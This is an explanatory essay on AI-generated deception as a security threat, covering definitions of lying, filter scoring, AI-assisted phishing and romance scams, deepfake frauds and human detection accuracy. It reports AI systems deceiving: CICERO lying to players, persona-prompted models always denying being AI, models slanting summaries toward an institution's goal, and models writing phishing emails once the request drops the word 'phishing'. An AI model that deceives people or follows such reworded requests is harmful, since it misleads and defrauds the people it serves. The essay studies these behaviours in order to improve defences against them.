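# AI-Generated Deception as a Security Threat and the Reliability of Filters That Detect It

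## What counts as AI-generated deception, and what a filter could flag

AI-generated deception is deception in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced the words, voice or images. It includes phishing messages, which pose as coming from a trusted sender, when a language model wrote them. Deepfakes, which are synthetic videos, images or recordings that imitate a real person or event, count when someone uses them to mislead. The term also covers misleading statements that an AI system produces but no person planned. Honest people use the same generators every day, so AI involvement is a poor guide to whether a message is deceptive.

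Email providers, banks, phone companies and AI developers run filters, programs that flag suspicious items automatically. "Flagging AI-generated deception" can mean detecting at least five different things: that a machine made the content, that its claims are false, that it is part of a fraud, that the sender is not who they claim to be, or that an AI model is stating something it represents internally as false. Each needs its own evidence. These distinctions come from the nature of deception, which philosophers studied long before language models existed.

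### Lying and deceiving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing that he is somewhere else. The prisoner has lied, even though the comrade happens to be in the cemetery and the guards find him there. The definition also excludes falsehoods repeated in good faith and includes lies that nobody believes.

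Deceiving differs from lying on nearly every point. Traditionally, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. If the target sees through the trick, the deceiver has only attempted to deceive. A person can deceive without making a statement, for example by wearing a police uniform without being an officer. True statements can also deceive. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a misleading truth a palter.

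The definitions of lying and deception are disputed. Some philosophers hold that a frightened witness who gives false testimony, expecting no one to believe it, lies without intending to deceive. Others, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, hold that people can deceive unintentionally. The economics paper *Truth and Deception* (2026) points out that perjury can depend on whether a statement is literally false, regardless of whether it fooled anyone. Under consumer-protection law, a statement can also count as misleading because of what it omits or selectively emphasises.

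### Definitions made for AI

Both traditional definitions depend on what the speaker believes and intends, and researchers disagree about whether an AI system believes or intends anything. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) avoids this dispute by defining deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A regular pattern of misleading behaviour is enough if it serves a goal such as winning a game or pleasing a user. The paper's main example is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then told England that it would defend England there. The definition also covers nonverbal behaviour, such as the feints of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game *StarCraft II*, which sent troops one way while preparing to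 attack elsewhere.

Park and colleagues' definition leaves out accidents. They also say that neither a chatbot's confabulations (facts it has made up) nor deepfakes in themselves involve an AI systematically manipulating anyone. Fraud is among the risks they discuss, but if a criminal uses a cloned voice to ask for a bank transfer, their definition counts the criminal as the deceiver, not the AI.

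Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines deception only by its effect on the person addressed. A statement is deceptive about some question if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", meaning after she has seen all the available relevant information and had adequate time to think. Suppose a saver thinks an investment has a 50% chance of being safe, but would lower that to 30% after reading everything public about it. A brochure that raises her estimate to 80% is deceptive. An alarmist article that lowers it to 5% is also deceptive, because it leaves her 25 points from her considered view, when she started 20 points away.

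Tarsney measures deception against the user's own considered view, while Park and colleagues need someone to judge which beliefs are false. Tarsney chose this standard to rule out paternalism. Under it, a system may not hide evidence about vaccine side effects to steer people to the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. The definition covers palters, one-sided selections of true facts, and the confabulations that Park and colleagues set aside. As worded, it applies only to language, so it excludes AlphaStar's feints.

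Tarsney's definition also counts honest mistakes as deception, and Thormann (2026) objects to this in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*. For example, a model might learn from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists, when it does not, and tell a user so, linking to a forum post as its source. The answer is deceptive under Tarsney's definition even though it matches the model's internal picture of the world. Thormann would reserve "strategic deception" for a system that causes a false belief, represents that belief internally as false, and acts from a desire-like state directed at producing it. Thormann defines these states by their role in guiding behaviour, loosely enough that a thermostat has rudimentary versions, which avoids most of the dispute over machine minds.

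Thormann and Tarsney have partly different aims. Bad advice about a medicine does the same harm whether it was an error or deliberate, and Thormann accepts Tarsney's point that a persuasive system is dangerous whatever goes on inside it. But Thormann replies that a system that tracks what its listener believes can adjust its story, and will therefore succeed more often than one that only produces falsehoods. A filter based on Thormann's definition would need to examine the model's internals, while one based on Tarsney's would look at the effect on the reader. Tarsney concedes that testing even one model directly against the semi-ideal standard would take thousands of hours of human work, so a filter has to use a proxy for that standard.

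### AI as the tool and AI as the source

When a scammer has a language model write phishing emails, the AI system is a tool. The false belief, the plan and the intention all belong to a person, and Tarsney notes that the law can treat the scammer exactly as if they had typed the emails themselves. The older theory already covers this case, since according to the encyclopedia people can lie to one another through machines, for instance by entering false answers at a cash machine.

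An AI system is the source of a deception when no person supplied the deceit. During one *Diplomacy* game, CICERO went offline for ten minutes. When a human player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Nobody at Meta wrote that excuse, and Meta had tried to train the system to be honest. A model that makes up a slander about a real person is at least the source of the falsehood, though it may have no aim.

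Much commercial use falls somewhere in between. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave twelve configurations of language models 160 decision scenarios, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each scenario came with three facts in favour and three against, all stipulated to be true. Every model summarised the facts twice, once under neutral instructions and once in the role of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up. Neither set of instructions told the models to deceive. The models almost never dropped unfavourable facts. Leaving out one such fact would move a summary's coverage score by 0.33, and the largest average shift was 0.03. However, the models moved favourable facts earlier and tilted the wording towards the institution's goal, so that a cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". The wording tilted this way in all twelve configurations,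 by 0.15 to 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1.

These scores measure how slanted the text is, not whether it deceived anyone. It is also hard to say whose intention the slant expresses, because the institution supplied only a goal and the model supplied the slant. In the Blog of the APA's *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (2025), the philosopher Judith Simon argues that deception should not require intent, because intent is often impossible to discern, the harm is the same without it, and requiring it makes developers harder to hold responsible. Simon acknowledges that dropping the requirement blurs the line between deceiving people and letting them make a mistake.

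### Four cases and five targets

Sorting messages by who made them (machine or human) and by whether they deceive gives a grid, and four invented cases test it.

- The secretary of a gardening club has a chatbot draft the monthly newsletter, checks it and sends it out. It is machine-made and honest.
- A fraudster types an email by hand, posing as the reader's bank and threatening to close the account unless the reader confirms a password. It is human-made and deceptive.
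- The same fraudster writes the email in another language and has an AI system translate it. The words are now machine-made and the scheme is still human.
- A bank's AI assistant answers a question about a risky fund with a sentence that is true and misleading.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of the last, in which the older model GPT-4o-mini wrote "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns" but left out the high risks. The remaining category in the grid, honest human-made content, includes ordinary correspondence.

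Only the translated scam and the fund answer are AI-generated deception. The table shows what a perfect detector for each target would flag.

| Case | Machine origin | False claims | Fraud | False identity | Model's own lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter drafted by AI | Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Scam typed by hand | Pass | Flag | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| Scam translated by AI | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | Pass |
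| True but misleading AI answer | Flag | Pass | Arguable | Pass | Pass |

An origin detector, a program that classifies content by whether a machine made it, flags the gardening club's newsletter and misses the hand-typed scam. It also flags the fund answer, but only because a machine wrote it, as with the newsletter. A perfect fact-checker would pass the fund answer, because every statement in it is true, but would flag an innocent mistake in the newsletter, such as a wrong date for the plant sale.

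Both scams involve fraud and a false identity, but either can occur without the other. A swindler who trades under a real name and never ships the goods passes any identity check. Simon describes customers who mistake a chatbot for a human agent, though the chatbot's answers may be accurate and the company may be cheating no one. A fraud filter judges whether a message or conversation is part of a fraud, regardless of who produced it, so it should not flag that chatbot. Whether it should flag the fund answer depends on how far the applicable law covers misleading omissions.

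The last column is empty because model lie detectors are designed to find a model's own lies, and none of the four cases contains one. The translating model renders someone else's sentence, and the bank's assistant says nothing false. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to recognise statements that the model believes to be false. They deliberately excluded misleading truths and deceptive intent from what the probes were meant to detect. In one test, two specially trained models both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so the visible text gave no clue to which denial was the lie, but a probe could tell the two apart almost perfectly. Such a probe needs access to the model's internal activity,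 which the recipient of an email does not have.

A lie detector and a claim checker can also give opposite results without either being wrong. The model with the seahorse emoji states a falsehood that it represents as true, so only the claim checker should flag it. If a model, like Sartre's prisoner, says something that it represents as false but that happens to be true, only the lie detector should flag it.

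### Scoring a filter

The evidence about filters often includes their detection rate, which is the share of targeted items they flag, and their false alarm rate, which is the share of innocent items they flag. Most filters give each item a score and flag those above a threshold, so both rates depend on where the operator sets the threshold. In this invented example, a fraud filter has scored 100 scam messages and 1,000 innocent ones.

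| | Low score | Medium score | High score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam messages | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Innocent messages | 900 | 80 | 20 | 1,000 |

If the operator sets the filter to flag only messages with high scores, it catches 60 of 100 scams (a detection rate of 60%) and flags 20 of 1,000 innocent messages (a false alarm rate of 2%). Setting the same filter to flag medium scores as well raises the detection rate to 90% and the false alarm rate to 10%.

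AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random target above a random innocent item, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 100 scams and 1,000 innocent messages in the table form 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 pairs. The scam scores higher in 60 × 980 + 30 × 900 = 85,800 pairs. The scores tie in 60 × 20 + 30 × 80 + 10 × 900 = 12,600 pairs, which add 6,300 at half weight. The AUROC is therefore 92,100 / 100,000, or about 0.92.

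An AUROC does not show how a filter performs at the threshold someone actually uses. For the hidden-goal test, Hollinsworth and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.5% and, at a fixed threshold, a detection rate of 94% with a false alarm rate of 3%. These numbers alone do not determine the share of flags that are correct, which also depends on how common the targets are.

All three numbers also depend on what the detector is supposed to detect. Suppose one honest letter typed by hand is added to the four cases above. A detector that perfectly identifies machine-generated text has an AUROC of 1 for machine origin on these five items. As a detector of deception, however, it catches two of the three deceptive items and flags one of the two honest ones, for an AUROC of 0.58. That figure would change with a different mix of mail, but no improvement in identifying machine-generated text would make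 the detector flag the scam that a person typed.

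## Why convincing machine lies are called a new kind of security threat

Fraudsters who send messages have traditionally had to choose between reaching many people and being persuasive. A generic phishing email costs almost nothing to send to a million people, but few of them believe it. Spear phishing, in which the attacker writes to one person using details of their life or work, succeeds far more often but takes skilled labour. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches.

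People who call AI-generated deception a new kind of security threat argue that attackers no longer face this choice. They rely on five premises: AI systems deceive as well as people do, each further attempt costs almost nothing, attackers can tailor every attempt to its target, an AI system can keep up a live conversation for weeks, and cloned voices and faces make it unsafe to trust what one sees and hears. The argument does not depend on whether AI systems have intentions, because in almost all of the evidence a person planned the deception and used the AI system as a tool.

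### Whether AI deceives as well as people do

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared phishing emails by AI and by human experts on 101 people recruited in and around universities. The study's AI tool used language models to search the web for each target, compile a profile, and write and send an email containing a link. One group received these emails unedited. For a second group, a researcher could correct the profile or the text before the email was sent. A third group received an email written by human experts, and a fourth received an ordinary scam email.

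The AI matched the experts, with 54% of recipients clicking in each case, but each group had only about 25 people, so one click changes a group's rate by about four percentage points. The participants had also signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which probably made an unexpected message less suspicious. The experts wrote one email about interdisciplinary research for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different email for each person.

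Czybik and colleagues ran a larger and more even comparison on the 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. Their program searched the web for each email address, summarised the first five results into a profile, chose a plausible sender and wrote the email. For 100 randomly chosen employees, a senior security researcher did the same job by hand from the same information, spending seven minutes on each email.

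| Share of recipients who clicked | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic email by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic email by AI | not tested | 3.7% |
| Tailored email by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored email by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored email by AI, with human corrections | 56% | not tested |

In the TU Braunschweig experiment, the human researcher drew 2.4 times as many clicks as the AI. Part of the gap may come from the team's use of small models, which an attacker could run on private hardware without an AI company being able to monitor them. In a small side trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles. Newer models have also surpassed those used in both experiments. Still, AI matched people at tailored deception in a small experiment but fell well short of them in this much larger one.

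The wider argument can hold despite that result, because an attacker who gets a click from one person in ten for three cents is probably no worse off than one who gets a click from one in four after seven minutes of expert work.

### What each further attempt costs

A fraudster's expected profit per target is the chance that the target pays, multiplied by the amount a paying victim loses, minus the cost of the attempt. Suppose that one target in 200 pays and that each victim loses $2,000, so the average target brings in $10. If a paid worker's conversation costs $20, the fraudster loses $10 per target. If an AI system holds an equally convincing conversation for $0.20, the fraudster gains $9.80 per target. Over 10,000 targets, there are 50 victims in either case, but the fraudster makes $98,000 with the AI system instead of losing $100,000 with paid workers.

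Lower costs also make more people worth targeting. A fraudster breaks even when p = c / V, where p is the share of targets who pay, c is the cost of each conversation, and V is the amount taken from each victim. If V is $2,000, one target in 100 must pay when a conversation costs $20, but only one in 10,000 when it costs $0.20. If one target in 200 pays, the same drop in cost lowers the break-even amount per victim from $4,000 to $40. Many people who were once too cautious or too poor to be worth a scammer's time become profitable targets.

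Heiding and colleagues put estimates into a similar model, assuming that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment and that each payment is worth $136. On those figures, an email earns about $1.70 whether an expert or the AI wrote it. But they counted 30 minutes of labour for each expert email and one minute for each AI email. An expert phisher would therefore earn $31.10 an hour less than the average US wage, and a phisher using the AI would earn $65.70 an hour more.

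This comparison probably exaggerates the AI's advantage. In the experiment, the experts' email was a single text for a group of about 25 people, so half an hour comes to just over a minute per person, and most of the difference disappears. The difference would return with larger and more varied groups because, as Heiding and colleagues point out, a single text would not work for them.

The 2.35% figure is another weakness, because it comes from legitimate online marketing. At the lowest rate the researchers considered, 0.6%, the AI phisher would also earn more in an ordinary job at US wages. They put the cost of building such a tool at $16,120, so a phisher in a low-wage country would have to target between 2,859 and 54,123 people to recover it, depending on the rate. They acknowledge that their profit estimates are probably too high because they left out the work of turning a click into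 money. They also expect that the largest profits may last only until people and companies adapt to the trick, which would lower p in the formula.

A more awkward objection is that, according to insiders, scam syndicates still find trafficked labour cheaper than automated access to a model. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed people from the compounds in Southeast Asia where these syndicates force trafficked workers to run online scams. A model can write one email for three cents, but a relationship that lasts for weeks needs hundreds of replies, and the trafficked workers earn far less than an expert's wage.

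### Tailoring every attempt

The TU Braunschweig experiment separates two things AI might contribute, fluent writing and personal detail. Fluency alone made no visible difference, since AI-written generic emails did no better than human-written ones. Tailoring the AI-written emails raised their click rate from 3.7% to 10.0%. The team produced 4,010 tailored emails in about 50 hours on one graphics processor, for roughly $120.

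The near-tripling partly reflects who received which email. Most recipients of the generic emails had no public information online that the researchers could have used for tailoring, and they may have differed in other ways, such as checking their email less. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to some people with public profiles, and between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the subgroup. Tailoring therefore probably increased clicks, but by less than a factor of three.

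More information did not always help the attacker. The people with the longest profiles clicked significantly less than the rest, whose rates were around 12%. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles more loosely and lost specific facts, but directly repeated the few details they took from short ones. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, about 40% of the people in the AI groups who explained their reaction said that personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% for the experts' email and none for the ordinary scam.

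Tailoring also weakens defences that depend on repetition. Many spam filters check for text or links that others have already reported, and an email written for one person matches none of these. When Czybik and colleagues tested TU Braunschweig's commercial filter on their emails, it flagged 1 of 3,949.

Other kinds of filter may do better. When Heiding and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how suspicious emails were, it flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But with only 18 legitimate emails tested, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 15%.

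AI companies have trouble stopping their models from writing phishing emails. Most models refused when Heiding and colleagues asked for a "phishing email" but complied when they asked for an "email". The researchers observe that a good phishing email and a legitimate one may differ only in the sender's intent.

A tailored message can also start a tailored conversation. In *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam* (2026), Russ Poldrack describes an email he received in October 2026 from a Gmail account in the name of the bestselling writer David Epstein, praising his book. The greeting, "Hi, Poldrack", seemed a little odd, but he answered in earnest. A reply arrived that night, and as the exchange continued he became fairly sure that no person was writing.

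### Keeping up a conversation for weeks

The longest test of AI in a deceptive conversation concerns romance-baiting, also known as pig butchering. Scammers contact strangers in large numbers, build a friendship or romance with the most promising over weeks or months, and then steer them into fake cryptocurrency investments. Gressel and colleagues call these stages Hook, Line and Sinker. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders. The insiders were 115 low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 people in more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

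The interviews showed that in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and Line stages, holding text conversations that followed scripts and playbooks. The other 13% managed the operation, ran its technology, laundered the money and handled the Sinker stage. The researchers conclude that 87% of scam labour is suitable for automation, but the percentage comes from that single division.

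All 34 insiders whom the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to improve the tone of rough drafts, translate messages into languages they did not speak, and draft replies from the chat history. A few operations were testing whether one worker could run several AI-assisted chats at once. No insider described a compound that had fully automated the Line stage. Syndicates relied on their most skilled people for the Sinker stage, because a mistake there could waste weeks of preparation.

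Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could build trust on its own. They told volunteers to expect seven days of WhatsApp chats with two people. One partner was a person trained for six hours in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that wrote its messages with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Additional software split the agent's replies into short messages, added typing errors and delays, summarised each day's chat so the model could refer back to it, and restarted the conversation after long silences.

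Thirty-two people enrolled and 22 finished. On standard questionnaires, they reported more trust in the AI partner than in the human one (p = 0.007; if there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about seven times in 1,000). They also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. Some participants briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses. On the last day, each partner asked the participants to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them and the human persuaded 18%.

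With 22 participants, those percentages mean that ten people complied with the AI and four with the human. The likelihood of a gap this large arising by chance depends on how many people installed both apps. An exact test gives p = 0.03 if all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, but p = 0.18, which is weak evidence, if none of them did. The requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle game.

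The human partners were also university recruits who took part as one of their work duties and lacked a scammer's months of practice. Participants had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial could not show whether an AI would hold a stranger's interest without such an agreement. No one risked money. The trial is good evidence that a model can pass as a friend for a week, but weaker evidence that it does so better than a scammer.

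Getting a model to deny that it was an AI took little effort. Gressel and colleagues gave models from three companies a human persona and asked them questions such as "Are you a bot?" 300 times in all. The models never admitted to being AI.

The team also tested three filters that companies offer to developers, using 250 AI-written romance-baiting dialogues that each covered seven days of the Hook and Line stages. Google's Perspective flagged 1.6% of the dialogues, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0% and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 18.8%. But every flag fell on a harmless message, such as an affectionate joke that OpenAI's tool classed as harassment. The researchers therefore counted all the flags as false positives and reported a detection rate of 0.0%.

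Under the earlier definition of detection rate, a flag on a scam dialogue counts as a detection whatever triggered it. OpenAI's tool flagged only 0.4% of ordinary chats, so its 18.8% detection rate suggests that it can weakly distinguish scams from ordinary chats. However, length alone may account for some of the difference, because a romance-baiting dialogue ran to between 210 and 350 turns and one flagged turn was enough to flag the whole dialogue.

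The same filters gave very different results on cruder frauds. Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of tax scams, which rely on urgency and threats, and 75.6% of e-commerce scams, which pressure the victim to return a fake overpayment. The other two filters flagged none of these scams, because their makers designed them mainly to find abusive language. In romance-baiting, the early messages are almost all kind. By the time money comes up, a human specialist has usually taken over, so the company whose model was used to build the trust may never see the fraud.

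Newer evidence also points to AI as an aid to human workers. Eric Huber, who investigates criminal groups for TD Bank, demonstrated the groups' software at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) reports that it included translation tools, reply generators and a customer database that sets workers daily contact targets. One app, Editone, combines a victim's profile with an invented persona to make replies more convincing, and includes voice cloning. Huber stressed that the tools do not automate the attacks but "help some poor person do the scamming". AI can therefore do part of what the premise about weeks of conversation describes, but syndicates are not known to work that way.

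### Familiar voices and faces

Cloned voices and faces matter because people often check a suspicious message by the sender's voice or face. In the best-known case, from 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with several deepfaked executives, as Biometric Update recounts in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*.

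A larger fraud hit Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, in 2026. Reuters, in *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026), reported that Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, believed a fraudulent request and told his finance department to arrange transfers abroad. Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice* adds details from Reuters' account, which relies on two unnamed sources. In February, Molesini received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller using the cloned voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the request. The bank sent about €95 million, mainly to China and Hong Kong.

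Fideuram discovered the fraud when it noticed irregularities in the transactions. It alerted banks and authorities in several countries, who helped recover about €53 million. About €36 million more disappeared through a network of accounts into cryptocurrency. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment, and neither Molesini nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation.

A cautious person might want a second trusted person to confirm the request, and the fraudsters faked that confirmation with the phone call. It is unclear from the case how much the cloned voice added. The scheme began with a written message that anyone could have typed, and the chairman might have acted on a call from a good impersonator. The fraud was exposed by the pattern of the payments, which does not depend on how a caller sounds.

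Gulf News also mentions a smaller case from 2025, in which fraudsters imitated an Italian minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad. The money was later recovered.

Attackers also use synthetic faces to break into computers. PC Gamer's *AI-assisted hacking group hits targets with a complicated 'social engineering' scam* summarises a February 2026 Google report on UNC1069, a group thought to operate from North Korea. The group used a hijacked account to invite people in the cryptocurrency business to a fake Zoom call. On the call, a deepfaked caller claimed to have technical problems and talked the target through troubleshooting commands that installed malware. In one version, the deepfake was of a cryptocurrency company's chief executive.

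These cases show that such attacks can work, but not how often, because a €95 million fraud reaches the news and a cloned voice that fooled nobody rarely does. *AI Security 2026* (2026), from the security company Sophos, cites broader data from the incident-response firm Mandiant, in which 11% of intrusions began with voice phishing and 6% with email phishing. The voice figure does not separate cloned voices from human callers.

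### How much of this is happening

The Internet Crime Complaint Center of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. PPC Land, a news site, reports that 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The centre received 1,008,597 complaints in total, with losses of $20.877 billion. AI-related complaints accounted for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

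Investment fraud dominates the AI losses, at $632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is about 7% of the $8.6 billion that people reported losing to all investment scams. Americans over 60 reported losing about $7.7 billion to online crime of all kinds, up 37% in a year, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

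The FBI acknowledges that its AI figures may be too low. It counts a complaint only if the complaint mentions AI, and victims usually cannot tell whether a chatbot translated or polished the messages. Witts reports that romance-baiting cost Americans at least $7.2 billion in 2025. If most compounds use AI as routinely as the insiders described to Gressel and colleagues, AI had some part in far more than $893 million of losses. Its involvement would not show that it caused those losses, because many of the same victims might have lost the same money to workers who wrote their messages without AI.

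Private estimates vary widely. Biometric Update cites a projection by the consultancy Deloitte that generative AI could drive US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, about twice the total losses reported to the FBI for 2025. The identity-verification company Veriff says in CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* (2026) that it recorded a 300% rise in deepfake-related fraud attempts against businesses this year. Veriff sells protection against such attempts, and the increase is hard to interpret without the starting number. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from more than 100 experts, concludes that criminal use of AI-generated content is well documented but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited.

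Fears about political misinformation involve a similar gap between what people produce and the effect it has. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content in experiments. CBS News cites a Wesleyan Media Project count of at least 220 AI-generated political ads before the 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns had spent more than $137 million on them by mid-October, compared with less than $50,000 that the project identified in the 2024 cycle. But many of these ads may deceive nobody, and spending does not measure how many voters changed their minds. Some of the harm may also come from people doubting authentic material. When rumours spread that Senator Mitch McConnell had died, some internet users dismissed a real photograph of him in hospital as a fake.

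### Old techniques at a new price

Sceptics accept most of these facts but question the word "new". Sophos, which monitors criminal forums and investigates attacks on its customers, finds that AI adds scale and better language to "the same deception techniques that worked before generative AI". Some forum members sell voice bots and synthetic profiles for romance fraud, and one recruiter sought a specialist in writing AI prompts. Others dismiss AI or worry that it will take their work. Sophos also warns that AI assistance usually leaves no trace in the data its investigators see, so criminals probably use AI more than any security company can prove.

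One of Sophos' cases shows how much modern scams still depend on people. Over several months, a victim in the UK received "lessons" about AI in group chats and then put money into a fake AI-powered investment platform. AI was mainly the bait, and a different person operated each of the friendly personas in the chats. When the victim worried about keeping almost £20,000 in cash at home, the scammers sent a courier to collect it within 24 hours, which they would have needed to do even if a model had written every message.

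That weakens the claim that AI has created a new form of deception more than the claim that it has created a new security problem. A defence can fail because an old attack becomes easier to carry out. Most people have never received a carefully researched fraudulent letter, largely because writing one would have taken a skilled criminal too long to be worthwhile. Spam filters that look for repeated text similarly relied on mass senders using much the same message for everyone. For single emails, the experiments at TU Braunschweig and by Heiding and colleagues give good reason to think that both protections are weakening.

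The change has gone less far in long conversations. Gressel and colleagues expect syndicates to automate more as models become cheaper to use and police raids make large compounds harder to run, but their interviews show that people still do the work. If this forecast proves right, the number of victims a syndicate can pursue at once will no longer depend on how many workers it can hold captive.

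## Whether people can protect themselves by being alert

Organisations often tell people to watch out for deceptive messages. Ho, Mirian and colleagues mention in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* that their university urges staff to "Be a Human Firewall". The argument that vigilance is not enough has four premises. People believe others by default and judge lies poorly, synthetic media lacks the flaws they look for, attacks are so rare that people miss them, and training changes behaviour very little. Good evidence supports each premise, but each also faces an objection that limits what it can prove.

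### Belief by default

According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory (2014), people presume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. Levine considers this a useful habit because it makes communication efficient and most communication is honest, but it also lets an occasional liar succeed.

People also do badly when an experimenter asks them to look for lies. In Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis, which Sanchez cites, people judging honesty from a speaker's behaviour were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, attributes the small margin above chance to a few very bad liars who give themselves away. Most people lie well, and how honest someone seems has little to do with whether they are honest. Averted eyes and fidgeting are poor clues. DePaulo and other colleagues examined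 158 possible cues across 120 studies and found that nearly three quarters had no relation to deception.

An average of 54% hides a difference between truths and lies. Because people lean towards belief, they judge honest statements more accurately than dishonest ones, and their overall accuracy depends on the mix:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

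Suppose someone judges 65% of truths and 43% of lies correctly. With equal numbers of each, their accuracy is 54%. If one statement in 100 is a lie, their accuracy rises to about 65% (0.99 × 65% + 0.01 × 43%), but they still believe 57% of the lies.

These experiments may underestimate how well people detect lies, because they usually let participants only watch or listen. In everyday life, according to Levine, people discover most lies afterwards, through a confession or evidence that contradicts what was said. His experiments also found that people do better when they know the context of a statement, or when the questioner chooses questions that draw out useful information. But merely questioning a speaker made observers more likely to believe the answer and did not make them more accurate.

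The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber take a more favourable view of human judgement, arguing that people exercise epistemic vigilance, meaning that they weigh how reliable a source is and how well a claim fits what they already know. Some research on deepfakes supports this. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) describes an experiment in which viewers doubted a politician's video when the statement seemed out of character, whether or not the video was fake. This kind of vigilance protects people from implausible stories, but not from the plausible ones that a competent fraudster tells.

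### Spotting synthetic voices, faces and text

If people cannot tell from someone's face that they are lying, they might still notice that the face is artificial. In *As good as chance*, Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers in which a total of 86,155 participants tried to tell deepfakes from authentic material.

| Medium | Average accuracy | Range of uncertainty | Results combined |
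|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38% to 83% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 48% to 67% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42% to 65% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37% to 66% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 49% to 62% | 67 |

Diel and colleagues describe performance as being at chance because every range includes 50%. But the ranges also include much better scores, especially for audio, and the average combines experiments that differed greatly in difficulty. Somoray and colleagues reviewed 40 studies and found average accuracies between 57.6% and 75.4% when researchers asked directly whether something was fake. When researchers did not mention fakes and waited to see whether viewers remarked on anything odd, detection ranged from 0% to 83.5%, depending largely on the quality of the fake.

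Most of that material came from older generators. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026 and concluded that people are generally unreliable at detecting AI-generated material. Seventeen of the studies reported no confidence that people could beat chance, and six reported that they could. Ramos' statistical test is weak, though, because it treats the number of judges as the sample size, however many items each judged. Two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With two judges, even a perfect score would give a confidence interval that starts at 34%, so the test could never count their results as better than chance.

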